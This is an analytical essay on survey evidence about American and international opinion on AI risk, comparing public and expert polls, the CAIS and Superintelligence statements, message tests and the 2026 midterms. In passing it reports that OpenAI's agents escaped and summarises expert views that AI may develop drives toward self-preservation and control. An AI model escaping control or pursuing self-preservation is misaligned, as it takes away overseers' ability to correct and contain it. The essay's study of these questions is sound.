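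Pew, however, found slightly more concern in the oldest group, at 59% to 55%. It asked people to weigh concern against excitement, and only 4% of the over-65s were mainly excited, so even a mildly worried older person could be counted as concerned. Quinnipiac's March poll found hardly any difference between generations, with 35% of Generation Z and 39% of baby boomers very concerned. On speed, YouGov's poll at the end of May found the opposite age pattern to AP-NORC's, with 28% of adults under 45 saying AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older people.

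Expected job losses are a plausible reason for the change among young people. The share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, and Gallup's figure for the same age group rose from 62% to 75% in a single year. Neither pollster asked why people had become more worried, but CBS News reported in September 2026 that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways.

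Women report more worry than men. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned. Eom and colleagues found a smaller gap, with 51% of women and 45% of men rating the risk to society as high.

Concern about AI varies little with education, or with household income up to $200,000. About 40% of people in each income bracket up to that level told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, compared with 31% of people above it. Excitement varied much more with income, from 29% of people in households earning under $50,000 to 52% in those earning over $200,000. The share who were very concerned differed by no more than a percentage point between graduates and non-graduates, and *U.S. Public Attitudes*, a study by a Wisconsin team, found the same for perceived risk.

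The surveys disagree most about party differences. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, but by June 2025 the two parties were level, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The gap in later polls ranges from almost none to very large.

| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans |
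|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| Eom and colleagues | October 2025 | Two highest risk ratings | 49% | 47% |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | Very concerned | 49% | 28% |
| YouGov | May–June 2026 | AI advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | Negative impact on the US | 41% | 36% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | AI developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

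Quinnipiac's 21-point gap is mostly a difference in intensity. It shrinks to 11 points, 89% to 78%, when the "somewhat concerned" are included. AP-NORC's gap may partly reflect Donald Trump's public arguments against slowing down, which made a question about speed partly a question about the president's policy. That can't be the full explanation, because a week earlier CBS News and YouGov had found that views on AI did not closely follow age or party. One can conclude only that Democrats have been at least as worried as Republicans in each of these polls since mid-2025.

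People who use AI a lot are more optimistic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of those who hadn't used it in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Heavy users were as likely to expect a positive impact as a negative one. Some of this must be self-selection, since people who dislike AI avoid it. Familiarity also doesn't always reassure people, who can find a chatbot useful at work and still fear what later systems might do. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. In 2023, YouGov found more fear of extinction among frequent users than among people who had never used AI.

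Quinnipiac, Annenberg and the Wisconsin team all published breakdowns of their results, but none by religion. Their results therefore don't show whether the clergy who signed the Superintelligence Statement had worried congregations.

The repeated polls above are all American, and Americans seem relatively uneasy about AI. Pew asked its concerned-or-excited question in 24 other countries and found less concern in many of them, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). But national differences were fairly small in Public First's six-country poll about AI destroying humanity. Europeans and Canadians may like AI in daily life better than Americans do without being much more confident about where it will lead.

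### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Opinion among American local officials shifted at about the same time as the public's. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked elected members of county, municipal and township governments the same questions in spring 2022 (524 people) and spring 2023 (504 people). Few of these officials would have had a professional reason to follow AI research in 2022.

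In the 2022 survey, 37% of the officials thought AI's overall effect up to the year 2100 would be positive and 35% thought it would be negative. A year later, 22% thought it would be positive and 55% negative. This 20-point rise in pessimism is larger than the 14-point rise Pew found among the public over a similar period, though the questions differ. The size of the change is a little uncertain because the two samples contained different people and the researchers also used this question as the outcome of a separate experiment. Support for regulating AI also rose, from 56% to 74%.

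The officials' worries for 2025 to 2050 were mostly about society and politics. Across both years combined, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 59% more political polarisation, while 56% thought AI would make a war between great powers more likely. About a quarter answered "I don't know" to the question about great-power war, and more than half said they did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI in their jobs. Democrats and Republicans held similar views of the dangers and differed mainly on policy.

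The survey is evidence that officials in a profession with no stake in AI companies were alarmed, though not that they feared extinction.

### Why lay and expert figures seldom match

The best-known figure for what AI researchers believe comes from a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Her team asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 people. The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher answers.

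AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's method against several criticisms. The team wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published at six leading venues, didn't mention risk in the invitation, and got answers from 15% of them. To test whether worried people were more likely to respond, it looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the figure, but it doesn't show that the figure is an accurate forecast. The survey is also three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

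The researchers' 5% can't be compared directly with the poll in which 27% of voters call extinction likely, because the 5% is the median researcher's estimate of the probability and the 27% is a share of people. The two figures therefore don't show that the public is five times as afraid. A comparison would need the share of researchers who put the chance above 50%, which the published averages don't give. With a mean of 16.2%, at most about a third of them can have answered 50% or higher (16.2 ÷ 50 = 0.32), and the true share is probably well below that.

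The questions also cover different outcomes. Grace's includes a world in which humans survive but permanently lose control, while most public polls ask about extinction or the destruction of humanity. Some questions set a deadline as short as ten years, and others set none. Respondents may not resemble the group they are meant to represent. An audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a question adapted from Grace's before the speakers began, and the typical answer was between 40% and 60%. The study attributes the large gap between this and Grace's result partly to who chose to attend, and also to small changes in wording, fixed answer ranges instead of free numbers, and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

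### When both groups answer the same question

Asking both groups the same question removes most of these problems. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 396 US voters and about 120 AI researchers to rate 18 possible harms, from loss of privacy to human extinction (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). Respondents used a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how likely each harm was "in the next decade or two", and another to rate how severe it would be.

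Voters rated the harms as more likely and more severe than the researchers did, and the difference was larger for severity. They also thought existential outcomes were more likely. But both groups considered existential disasters much less likely than economic or ethical harms, and much worse if they happened. The authors declined to say which group was closer to the truth. Researchers might play down dangers they are helping to create, and voters might overreact to vivid subjects such as terrorism.

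The study's weak point is its expert sample. The team invited 8,000 researchers who had published at the top machine-learning conferences, and 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part. They were offered $50 for a ten-minute survey answered with sliders, and nobody knows whether unusually worried or unusually relaxed researchers were more likely to accept. The public was also more pessimistic than AI experts in a 2024 Pew survey, which asked a broader question. According to The Next Web (2026), 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts.

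A newer comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), reverses the order. In the May and June 2026 round of a regular survey, the institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%.

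So experts fear some AI dangers at least as much as the public does, contrary to the common claim that the public is more afraid. An event that kills fifty people is far smaller than most of those the voters rated in 2023. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which people outside the field may not think of. Three years of AI progress may also have worried the experts more than it worried everyone else.

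The word "expert" also covers different people in the two studies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 people from industry, academia and other fields. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 who answered an earlier round included 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. The economists and think tank staff made up more than half of that group. Their professions are outside technical AI work, and many of them would probably count as non-specialists if they signed a statement.

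The panel also estimated the chance of a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by then. These figures can't serve as an update of Grace's 5%, because they include disasters far short of extinction and exclude a loss of control in which no one dies.

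### Why experts disagree with each other

Experts disagree with each other as much as they disagree with the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience and found that their opinions fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others were exaggerating the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

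The experts who worried least also knew least about the ideas behind the warnings. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Field suggests explaining such concepts better, but the link doesn't show that learning them makes people worried, because worried people have more reason to read about them. The sample is also small and partly hand-picked. One in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from a fellowship programme on AI risk that Field also belonged to.

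Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

Lay people, like experts, seem divided over whether AI is a tool. In the Wisconsin survey, 42% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Among Field's experts, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals or drives of their own. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the first statement is about current systems, but a person who accepts either statement has little reason to fear that AI will escape human control.

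## What people want done and how much it matters to them

Most Americans agree that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and larger majorities want independent safety standards and slower development. But very few name AI when pollsters ask which issues matter most to them. Answering a pollster's question takes less initiative than choosing to act on one danger, as signatories did, so wide agreement with a statement is weak evidence that the public shares its signatories' priorities.

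### Polls that used the CAIS sentence

The CAIS statement, which ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, is a single sentence, so pollsters can quote it in full. Rethink Priorities (2023) tested it within days of its release and estimated that 59% of US adults agreed. A July 2023 YouGov poll for a new advocacy group found that 70% of US voters agreed, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*.

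Other groups have agreed less often. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 40% of students agreed. Dupont (2023), writing for Public First, reported 48% for Britain. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), conducted for the British government, tested the sentence in nine countries, including the United States.

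| Poll | Date | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | 59% | 26% |
| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% | – |
| Dupont | Published October 2023 | British public | 48% | 12% |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | October 2023 | About 1,100 adults in each of nine countries | 40% (Germany) to 56% (South Korea) | 13% at most |
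| Hirabayashi and colleagues | April 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | About 40% | – |

The 11-point gap between the first two polls is poor evidence that support grew that summer, because neutral answers could explain all of it. Rethink Priorities let people stay neutral, and 12% did. Among those who took a side, 69% agreed (59 ÷ 85), almost exactly the share YouGov found.

Undecided people also account for much of the difference between countries. Agreement was lowest in Germany, at 40%, but no more than 13% disagreed in any country, so Germans who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by at least three to one. In Rethink Priorities' American poll, the ratio was only 2.3 to one. At most 56% of Americans in the nine-country survey agreed and at most 13% disagreed, which is half the disagreement Rethink Priorities had found four months earlier. The drop in both agreement and disagreement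 probably reflects the answer options more than any change of mind.

The Harvard result is harder to dismiss. With 273 respondents, the margin of error is about six points, so these students really were less convinced than the American public had been. Age may partly explain the difference, because Rethink Priorities also found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI agreed more often than those who hadn't, though worried students may have been more likely to choose such a class. Harvard audiences also vary a lot. Before the 2026 public lecture described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 93% of the audience members in the study agreed with the same sentence.

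### Reasons for agreeing and disagreeing

People can agree with the CAIS statement without expecting extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked the same respondents for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 15% and the most common was about 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can still reasonably want governments to work on reducing it.

People can agree with the sentence without worrying much about AI. In that poll, an estimated 68% of adults worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in daily life, and 59% agreed with the sentence, so at least 27% must have been in both groups. The researchers also cautioned that people who endorse the sentence may not endorse specific policies based on it.

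Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey that asked a new sample to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the statement. The researchers sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed, a little over 300 people, and placed some comments in more than one category. They didn't formally sort the comments of people who agreed, because many just repeated that AI was a risk.

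| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI will bring benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

The most common objection was to the ranking. Many people thought nuclear war or pandemics were plainly worse, or asked why the sentence left out climate change. Someone who objects to the ranking could still support strict rules for AI companies, so the 26% who disagreed in the first poll aren't all opponents of AI regulation. Hardly anyone mentioned science fiction, though campaigners sometimes assume that the main obstacle is an association with films about killer robots.

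Respondents younger than the median were more likely to say that other problems came first (43%, compared with 28% of older respondents). The researchers found this while exploring the data and wanted a larger study to confirm it. They also warned that people may not know their real reasons and may invent plausible ones when surveyed.

### Do 95% of Americans oppose a race to superintelligence?

For the Superintelligence Statement, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of its own instead of testing the statement's 30 words. The firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlights three results:

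- 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.
- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- 5% wanted the technology developed "as quickly as possible".

The institute described the 5% as support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development. In Hardin's press release, Tegmark went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

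The pollster's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), doesn't support that claim. It sorts respondents into people who were "not bought in" to developing superhuman AI under current conditions (64%), people who were "bought in" (16%) and an "ambiguous" group (16%). Being bought in meant wanting development either as quickly as possible or "through normal business processes". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the split within the 64%. Together the sources yield this breakdown:

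| How superhuman AI should be developed | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder | About 4% |

Tegmark's 95% includes everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible". That covers the 11% who were content with normal business processes, which fairly describes how AI companies work now, along with the ambiguous group and the remainder. The institute has some grounds for its reading of the status quo, since about half of the respondents expected advanced AI to arrive quickly and with minimal safeguards. But people who reject the most extreme option don't necessarily reject the present system.

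Another question in the poll supports the same conclusion. Bryson Gillette tested how much adults knew about what AI can already do, and 15% scored low. Of that group, 39% supported "unrestricted development" when asked about it separately. These supporters alone make up almost 6% of the sample (0.15 × 0.39), so total support must have been above 5%. Some of them may also have supported stricter approaches, because respondents could back several.

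The 5% also comes from a question about how to develop the technology, but views on a race may depend on who else is competing. In the same poll, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 19% called it a bad one. Since 64% opposed building it under current conditions, at least 23% of adults held that view and also saw competition as a good reason to build it. Those people might well answer differently if asked whether they want a race than if asked whether they want to lose one.

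The poll does show a four-to-one majority against developing superhuman AI under present conditions. But part of that majority chose an option that was easy to accept. Few people would want a powerful technology before anyone had confirmed that it could be controlled, and the option didn't mention any drawback of waiting. The 30% who answered "never" made a harder choice, because they had to give up the benefits permanently.

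Respondents had also read a description of superhuman AI. According to this text, companies intend to build such systems, many researchers believe they could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, proponents expect enormous benefits, and critics warn of extreme risks. The description is fairly balanced and gave people something definite to judge. But most Americans have never seen it, so the answers only show what people think after a short briefing.

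Under the statement, any prohibition would stay until there is "strong public buy-in". In the poll, only 16% had bought in by Bryson Gillette's definition, though nobody has said what percentage would count as strong.

### Stopping, slowing down or carrying on

By September 2026, company leaders were calling for a slowdown, and pollsters asked more directly about pace. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down, so 77% wanted a slower pace. CBS News similarly summarized its own poll that month as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

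Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that in Politico's poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Among people who voted Democratic for president in 2024, 58% favoured a pause, compared with 44% of those who voted Republican. Fewer than one in six people in each group were undecided, so the share must have been well above 22% among people who hadn't voted for either party's candidate.

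The Quinnipiac and Politico results look further apart than they are. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an answer, while Politico asked people to choose between "pause" and "continue." If all of Quinnipiac's 30% chose a pause, only 18 points of the 47% who want to slow down would have to do the same to produce Politico's 48%. The rest could choose "continue" or say they don't know.

Opinion on a pause is similar in other rich countries. The Russian news site 72news.ru, citing a TASS report on Politico's survey of 12,407 people, gives figures of 50.8% for Britain, 50.2% for Canada, 48.3% for France, 47.7% for the United States and 45.1% for Germany. These are almost certainly the shares who wanted a pause, because the American figure matches the 48% who did, although the site describes them as the shares who see risks in uncontrolled AI development. For Spain it gives only the share who wanted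 development to continue, 39.8%, well above the American 31%.

Most voters wanted to slow AI development even before the events of 2026. In the July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% preferred to slow it down and 8% to speed it up. Support for a pause may not have grown since then. The April 2023 polls on a six-month pause found between 51% and 61% in favour, compared with 48% in Politico's poll, though the comparison is loose because the 2023 questions described a short, partial pause.

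More people support AI safety rules than support any particular pace of development. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 91% thought it at least somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. When asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, 86% were in favor and 9% were opposed. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found the same preference abroad in 2023, when the share agreeing that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. Even Japan's figure was higher than agreement with the CAIS statement in any of the nine countries.

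### How one person can hold all these views

A voter can, without contradicting herself, want AI to cure diseases, fear that it will escape control, demand outside inspections, oppose a complete stop and want her country to stay ahead of China. Inspections and a slower pace are a way to get the cures with less danger. People want both new medicines and drug trials for a similar reason.

In Bryson Gillette's poll, 67% of adults said that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said that the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. At least 33% must have accepted both reasons. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults, and its director, Steven Kull, concluded that Americans are wary of government regulation but more wary of AI that develops without constraints.

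The wishes for caution and for staying ahead do conflict if other countries refuse to slow down. When Fox News made voters choose in a December 2025 poll, eight in ten preferred careful development that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The question couldn't identify people who wanted both, but the result suggests that most voters would give up staying ahead first, at least when no rival has actually pulled ahead. An international agreement would spare them the choice, and both the insiders' letter and the Team Human petition call for international action.

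These polls show less about what people would give up. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentions slower development as a drawback, but 77% of the same respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or stop anyway, so to them it was a benefit. A harder test would be to ask whether people would accept higher prices, a weaker economy or a delayed medical treatment. People may also support policies that conflict. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI, yet regulating AI like ordinary software was among the three most popular approaches.

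### Most people who expect extinction don't rank AI as a top issue

Salience is how high a person ranks an issue among the most important problems. It matters because politicians can safely ignore an opinion that won't lose them votes. The clearest measurement for extinction comes from The Argument's poll in which 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely. The Argument also asked these voters for their top two issues. Only 6% of all voters polled named AI, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI.

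About 27% of voters thought AI would probably end humanity, and 25% thought so but didn't put AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% of voters, some 60 people in the sample, who expected extinction and put AI in their top two. AI was a top-two issue for about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27) and about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). These rates are rough, because with rounding the overlap could be anywhere from one point to three. But people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a leading issue. Most of the voters who named AI didn't expect extinction, so they presumably had something else in mind, such as jobs.

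The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong. A respondent who can pick only two issues may pick the cost of living and health care and still care a good deal about AI. She may also have taken the question to be about what politicians can fix, or have called extinction "likely" without thinking much about it.

Another explanation, from Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, is that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compared AI with abortion, noting that polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade gave little hint of how much the decision would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that it would take a crisis for AI to affect voters in the same way.

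The gap between agreeing and caring also appears among the Harvard students. About 40% of them agreed with the CAIS sentence, but when Hirabayashi and colleagues asked them to write down their biggest concerns about generative AI, only 9 of the 134 answers the researchers sorted were about extinction. Job loss was the most common concern, with 44 answers, followed by overreliance, misinformation and misuse. An open question like this is a good check on concern because it doesn't suggest an answer.

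AI probably used to rank even lower. An earlier AI Impacts review of opinion surveys found that less than 1% of people considered AI the most important political issue. That figure can't be compared exactly with The Argument's 6%, which counts people who named AI as one of their top two issues.

### A test of 18 messages

If AI ranks low, campaigners need to know which warnings are most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

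The study used best-worst choice scaling, also called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling.

Two choices give a lot of information. If someone picks message A as best and D as worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. That settles five of the six possible pairs, and only the order of B and C stays unknown. With 60 places to fill (15 × 4), each person saw each message a little more than three times on average, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

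score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

A message's score runs from −1, if everyone always picks it as worst, to +1, if everyone always picks it as best. A message shown 3,500 times, and chosen as best 900 times and as worst 550 times, would score +0.10. This method has an advantage over ordinary ratings because people can't call every message "very compelling".

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Scores for the three messages about children also varied least, so the theme seems to work however a campaigner phrases it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score. The researchers write in their abstract that it came last across all demographics, but in their detailed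 results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method can only compare messages with each other. Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores balance around zero, and some theme must finish last even if all six would move people. The researchers' conclusion that existential risk fails to mobilise the public therefore goes beyond their data. To support it, they would have needed to show some people one message and others none, then count who signed a petition. It is also much easier to call a message compelling than to act on it. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to jobs as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

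Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one could pull down the average. The average for mental health, for example, rises to zero when one line about an AI therapist is excluded. Different messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

### Why extinction may have scored so low

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death. Under terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, which would make rapid self-improvement by AI sound unrealistic. The third is the self-reference effect. People remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives, which is hard to do with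 an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

Research in other fields supports all three effects, but the team acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they operate in warnings about AI. The message test gives some reason to doubt the first effect. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet they scored better than the ones about existential risk. Participants in the focus groups brought up the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and the theme of children did very well, so fear of death doesn't seem to put people off when they can picture the victim.

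The self-reference effect fits the results better, because most people have had a job and know a child. The team uses the same idea to explain an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which dramatised a nuclear war and had a large effect on public opinion. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

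A simpler explanation is that many people doubt the claim or think it can wait. Those were among the main reasons people gave Rethink Priorities for rejecting the CAIS statement. People who think AI isn't a threat yet could be underestimating fast growth, but they could equally have reached a considered view of how good AI was at the time. The message test can't separate these explanations because it recorded which messages people preferred, not why.

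The researchers also present Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the CAIS statement came out in May 2023 but stayed very low, and they barely changed with the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news reports of individual deaths, most of all in August 2025, after the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation" rose from close to zero at the same time.

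This is suggestive, but search data are a poor measure of how much an issue matters to people. Google scales its charts to the busiest point, so a burst of searches about suicide makes every other line look flat. Someone worried about extinction might search for "superintelligence" or the name of a scientist in the news, or not search at all. And a rise in searches for "AI regulation" during heavy news coverage doesn't show that people wanted regulation because of the deaths. The researchers acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting involvement.

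Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others for a campaign agency and a European think tank. They write as advocates who want the public to demand stronger AI policy. They take the extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make it look unpersuasive. But they had a strategy to defend, because Seismic had already surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025 and picked out jobs and relationships as promising themes. The team then wrote the messages used to test those themes.

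The June survey is useful because little data on how much AI matters to people comes from outside the United States. Across the five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The researchers conclude that people see AI as one of a wider set of pressures making life less secure.

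The researchers propose campaigning on jobs and children to win rules such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, then relying on the same rules to reduce catastrophic risks. The 86% support for independent standards in the Quinnipiac poll suggests that voters would accept such rules. But anger about chatbots may not produce them, and the researchers admit that a campaign could end with only parental controls.

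### AI in the November 2026 midterms

The message test and The Argument's poll came before OpenAI's agents escaped and before company leaders called for a slowdown. If people were ignoring AI risk because nothing had happened yet, those events could have made it matter more to them. Polls taken around the midterm elections partly show whether they did.

In October, Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reported that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy (45%) and ahead of environment and climate policy (41%). The economy ranked first (84%). Among voters supporting Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of those supporting Republican candidates.

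Pew let voters call any number of issues very important. The percentages for its 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter gave that answer for about eight of them. With a limit of two, AI would have scored far below 44%, so the increase from The Argument's 6% doesn't mean that AI had become seven times as important.

The comparison shows that part of the gap between concern and salience comes from how concern is reported. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about a threat to human survival, but that figure includes 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned. The 38% who were "very concerned" is close to Pew's 44%. The two polls used different samples and questions, and Pew's covered AI in general, but the shares giving strong answers are much closer than the headlines suggest.

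In the 2026 elections, AI mattered to voters mostly because of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one in their community. Several candidates had campaigned on the issue, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. But it wasn't decisive for most people. About nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and roughly as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When asked to pick the most important issue from a list, voters most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy.

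Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of fear of extinction. Earlier CBS polling traced it to worries about the environment and local resources. The two are somewhat related, because voters who thought AI would do more harm than good also tended to oppose a data centre nearby. But the exit poll doesn't distinguish voters who oppose a data centre because of its water use from those who oppose it because they fear superintelligence.

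## Why people outside AI research signed

Hardin's press release for the Superintelligence Statement quotes nine signatories from outside AI research, and only one mentions extinction. Four warn about losing control of the technology, and seven talk about the good AI could do.

| Signatory | Background | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Fry | Actor | Nobody could understand or control such a power |
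| Yuval Noah Harari | Historian | It would break the system that human civilisation runs on |
| Prince Harry | Digital safety campaigner | AI should serve people, not replace them |
| Mary Robinson | Former Irish president | It threatens common humanity, dignity and justice |
| Johnnie Moore | Evangelical leader | It is dangerous, immoral and unnecessary |
| Walter Kim | Evangelical leader | A race without moral limits would waste AI's power to relieve suffering |
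| Joseph Gordon-Levitt | Actor | Companies want it for profit, at the expense of children and everyone's attention |
| Jon Wolfsthal | Former National Security Council official | A lethal technology might escape human control |
| Mark Beall | Former Pentagon AI policy official | Researchers warn of extinction, so prudence means listening |

These quotations come from a campaign, and the Future of Life Institute chose which ones to print. Some of the wording is very similar. Moore and Harari both call superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and Moore and Gordon-Levitt both contrast it with AI tools that "help cure diseases". The institute's own text in the release makes the same contrast. The signatories may have read the same briefing, or the institute may have picked statements that fitted its message. The release prints Prince Harry's statement twice, and only the longer version ends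 with his warning that there is no second chance.

The release has no quotations from Susan Rice, Mike Mullen, Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck or Paolo Benanti. Bannon, Beck and Benanti have explained their views elsewhere. Rice's career suggests that she signed for national security reasons, but that is a guess.

### Moral duty and human dignity

Moore is the only one of the nine who calls building superintelligence immoral in itself. His objection sounds permanent, even though the sentence he signed is conditional. Kim, the other evangelical, signed the same sentence but objects to building superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which leaves open that someone might one day build it properly.

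The best evidence of Benanti's reasons is an appeal that he helped to write in Rome a month before the Statement. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (Benanti, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) addresses Pope Leo XIV, the world's leaders and "all people of good will". Several of its 11 principles would rule out things that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence might do. Under these principles, nobody may use AI to make humanity redundant, let it decide who lives or dies, or grant it legal personhood. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025), a first-hand account by a member of the working group, describes the group's task as reflecting on what it means to remain human.

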